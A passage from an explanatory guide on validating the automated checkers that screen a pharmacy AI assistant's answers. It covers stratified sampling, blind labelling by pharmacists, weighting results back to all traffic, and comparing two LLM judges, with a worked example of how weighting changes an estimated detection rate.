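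1. **Draw the sample.** Take answers at random from those the checker flagged and from those it passed, with a larger share of the flagged ones. If the checker returns a score, take extra answers from the middle of the range, where most mistakes are. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this to validate a model that searched police reports.
2. **Label it.** Have two pharmacists label each answer by written rules, without seeing any checker's verdict, and a third settle disagreements. Record how often the first two agree. In OpenAI's work on mental health, clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses, and when experts disagree that often, small differences between checkers mean little.
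3. **Run every candidate on the same answers.** Compare the LLM judge from memory, exact lookup, retrieval with a verifier, and the combination. Count abstentions separately from passes.
4. **Weight the results back to all traffic.** Each labelled answer should count for as many answers as it represents.
5. **Report each topic and language separately.** Give the detection rate, false positive rate and decided share, with the number of labelled answers behind each. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and advises developers to do their own testing.
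6. **Set the thresholds on half of the labelled answers and test them on the other half.** Then run the checker for a while without letting it block anything. This shows how many customers it would have interrupted, which matters because false positives in live use can seriously annoy users and raise maintenance costs, as *TWGuard* (2026) reports from experience.
7. **Repeat after every change.** A new assistant model, judge, prompt, search provider or drug list can change the error rates. Because providers can alter a model without changing its name, label a small fresh sample every month as well.

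The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the better of the two checkers flags 572 of the day's 10,000 answers and passes 9,428. The pharmacists label half of the flagged answers and find 90 bad ones, then label a tenth of the passed answers and find 2. Without weighting, the checker seems to have caught 90 of 92 bad answers, or 98%. But each labeled answer represents two answers if it was flagged and ten if it was passed, so the checker caught an estimated 180 bad answers and missed 20, a detection rate of 90%.

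Even this estimate is rough because it depends on just two missed answers. With so few misses, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled flagged and unflagged cases in a similar way, had trouble finding 100 confirmed violations, and ended up with wide margins of error. A pharmacy can add planted errors for rare topics, but it should report those results separately because planted errors may be easier to catch than the assistant's real mistakes.

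To choose between two checkers, pharmacists can concentrate on the answers where the verdicts differ. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two LLM judges on 3,000 responses. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, then weighted the two groups. DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to err by rejecting answers the researcher accepted, and Claude by accepting answers the researcher rejected. For a pharmacy checking doses, the direction of the errors would matter more than the 1.4-point difference.

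The labelled sample can also correct the checker's estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for doing this that includes a margin of error. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small and can be biased when the set doesn't match live answers. If the corrected error rate jumps after an update, the pharmacists should label new answers before deciding whether the assistant or the checker has changed.
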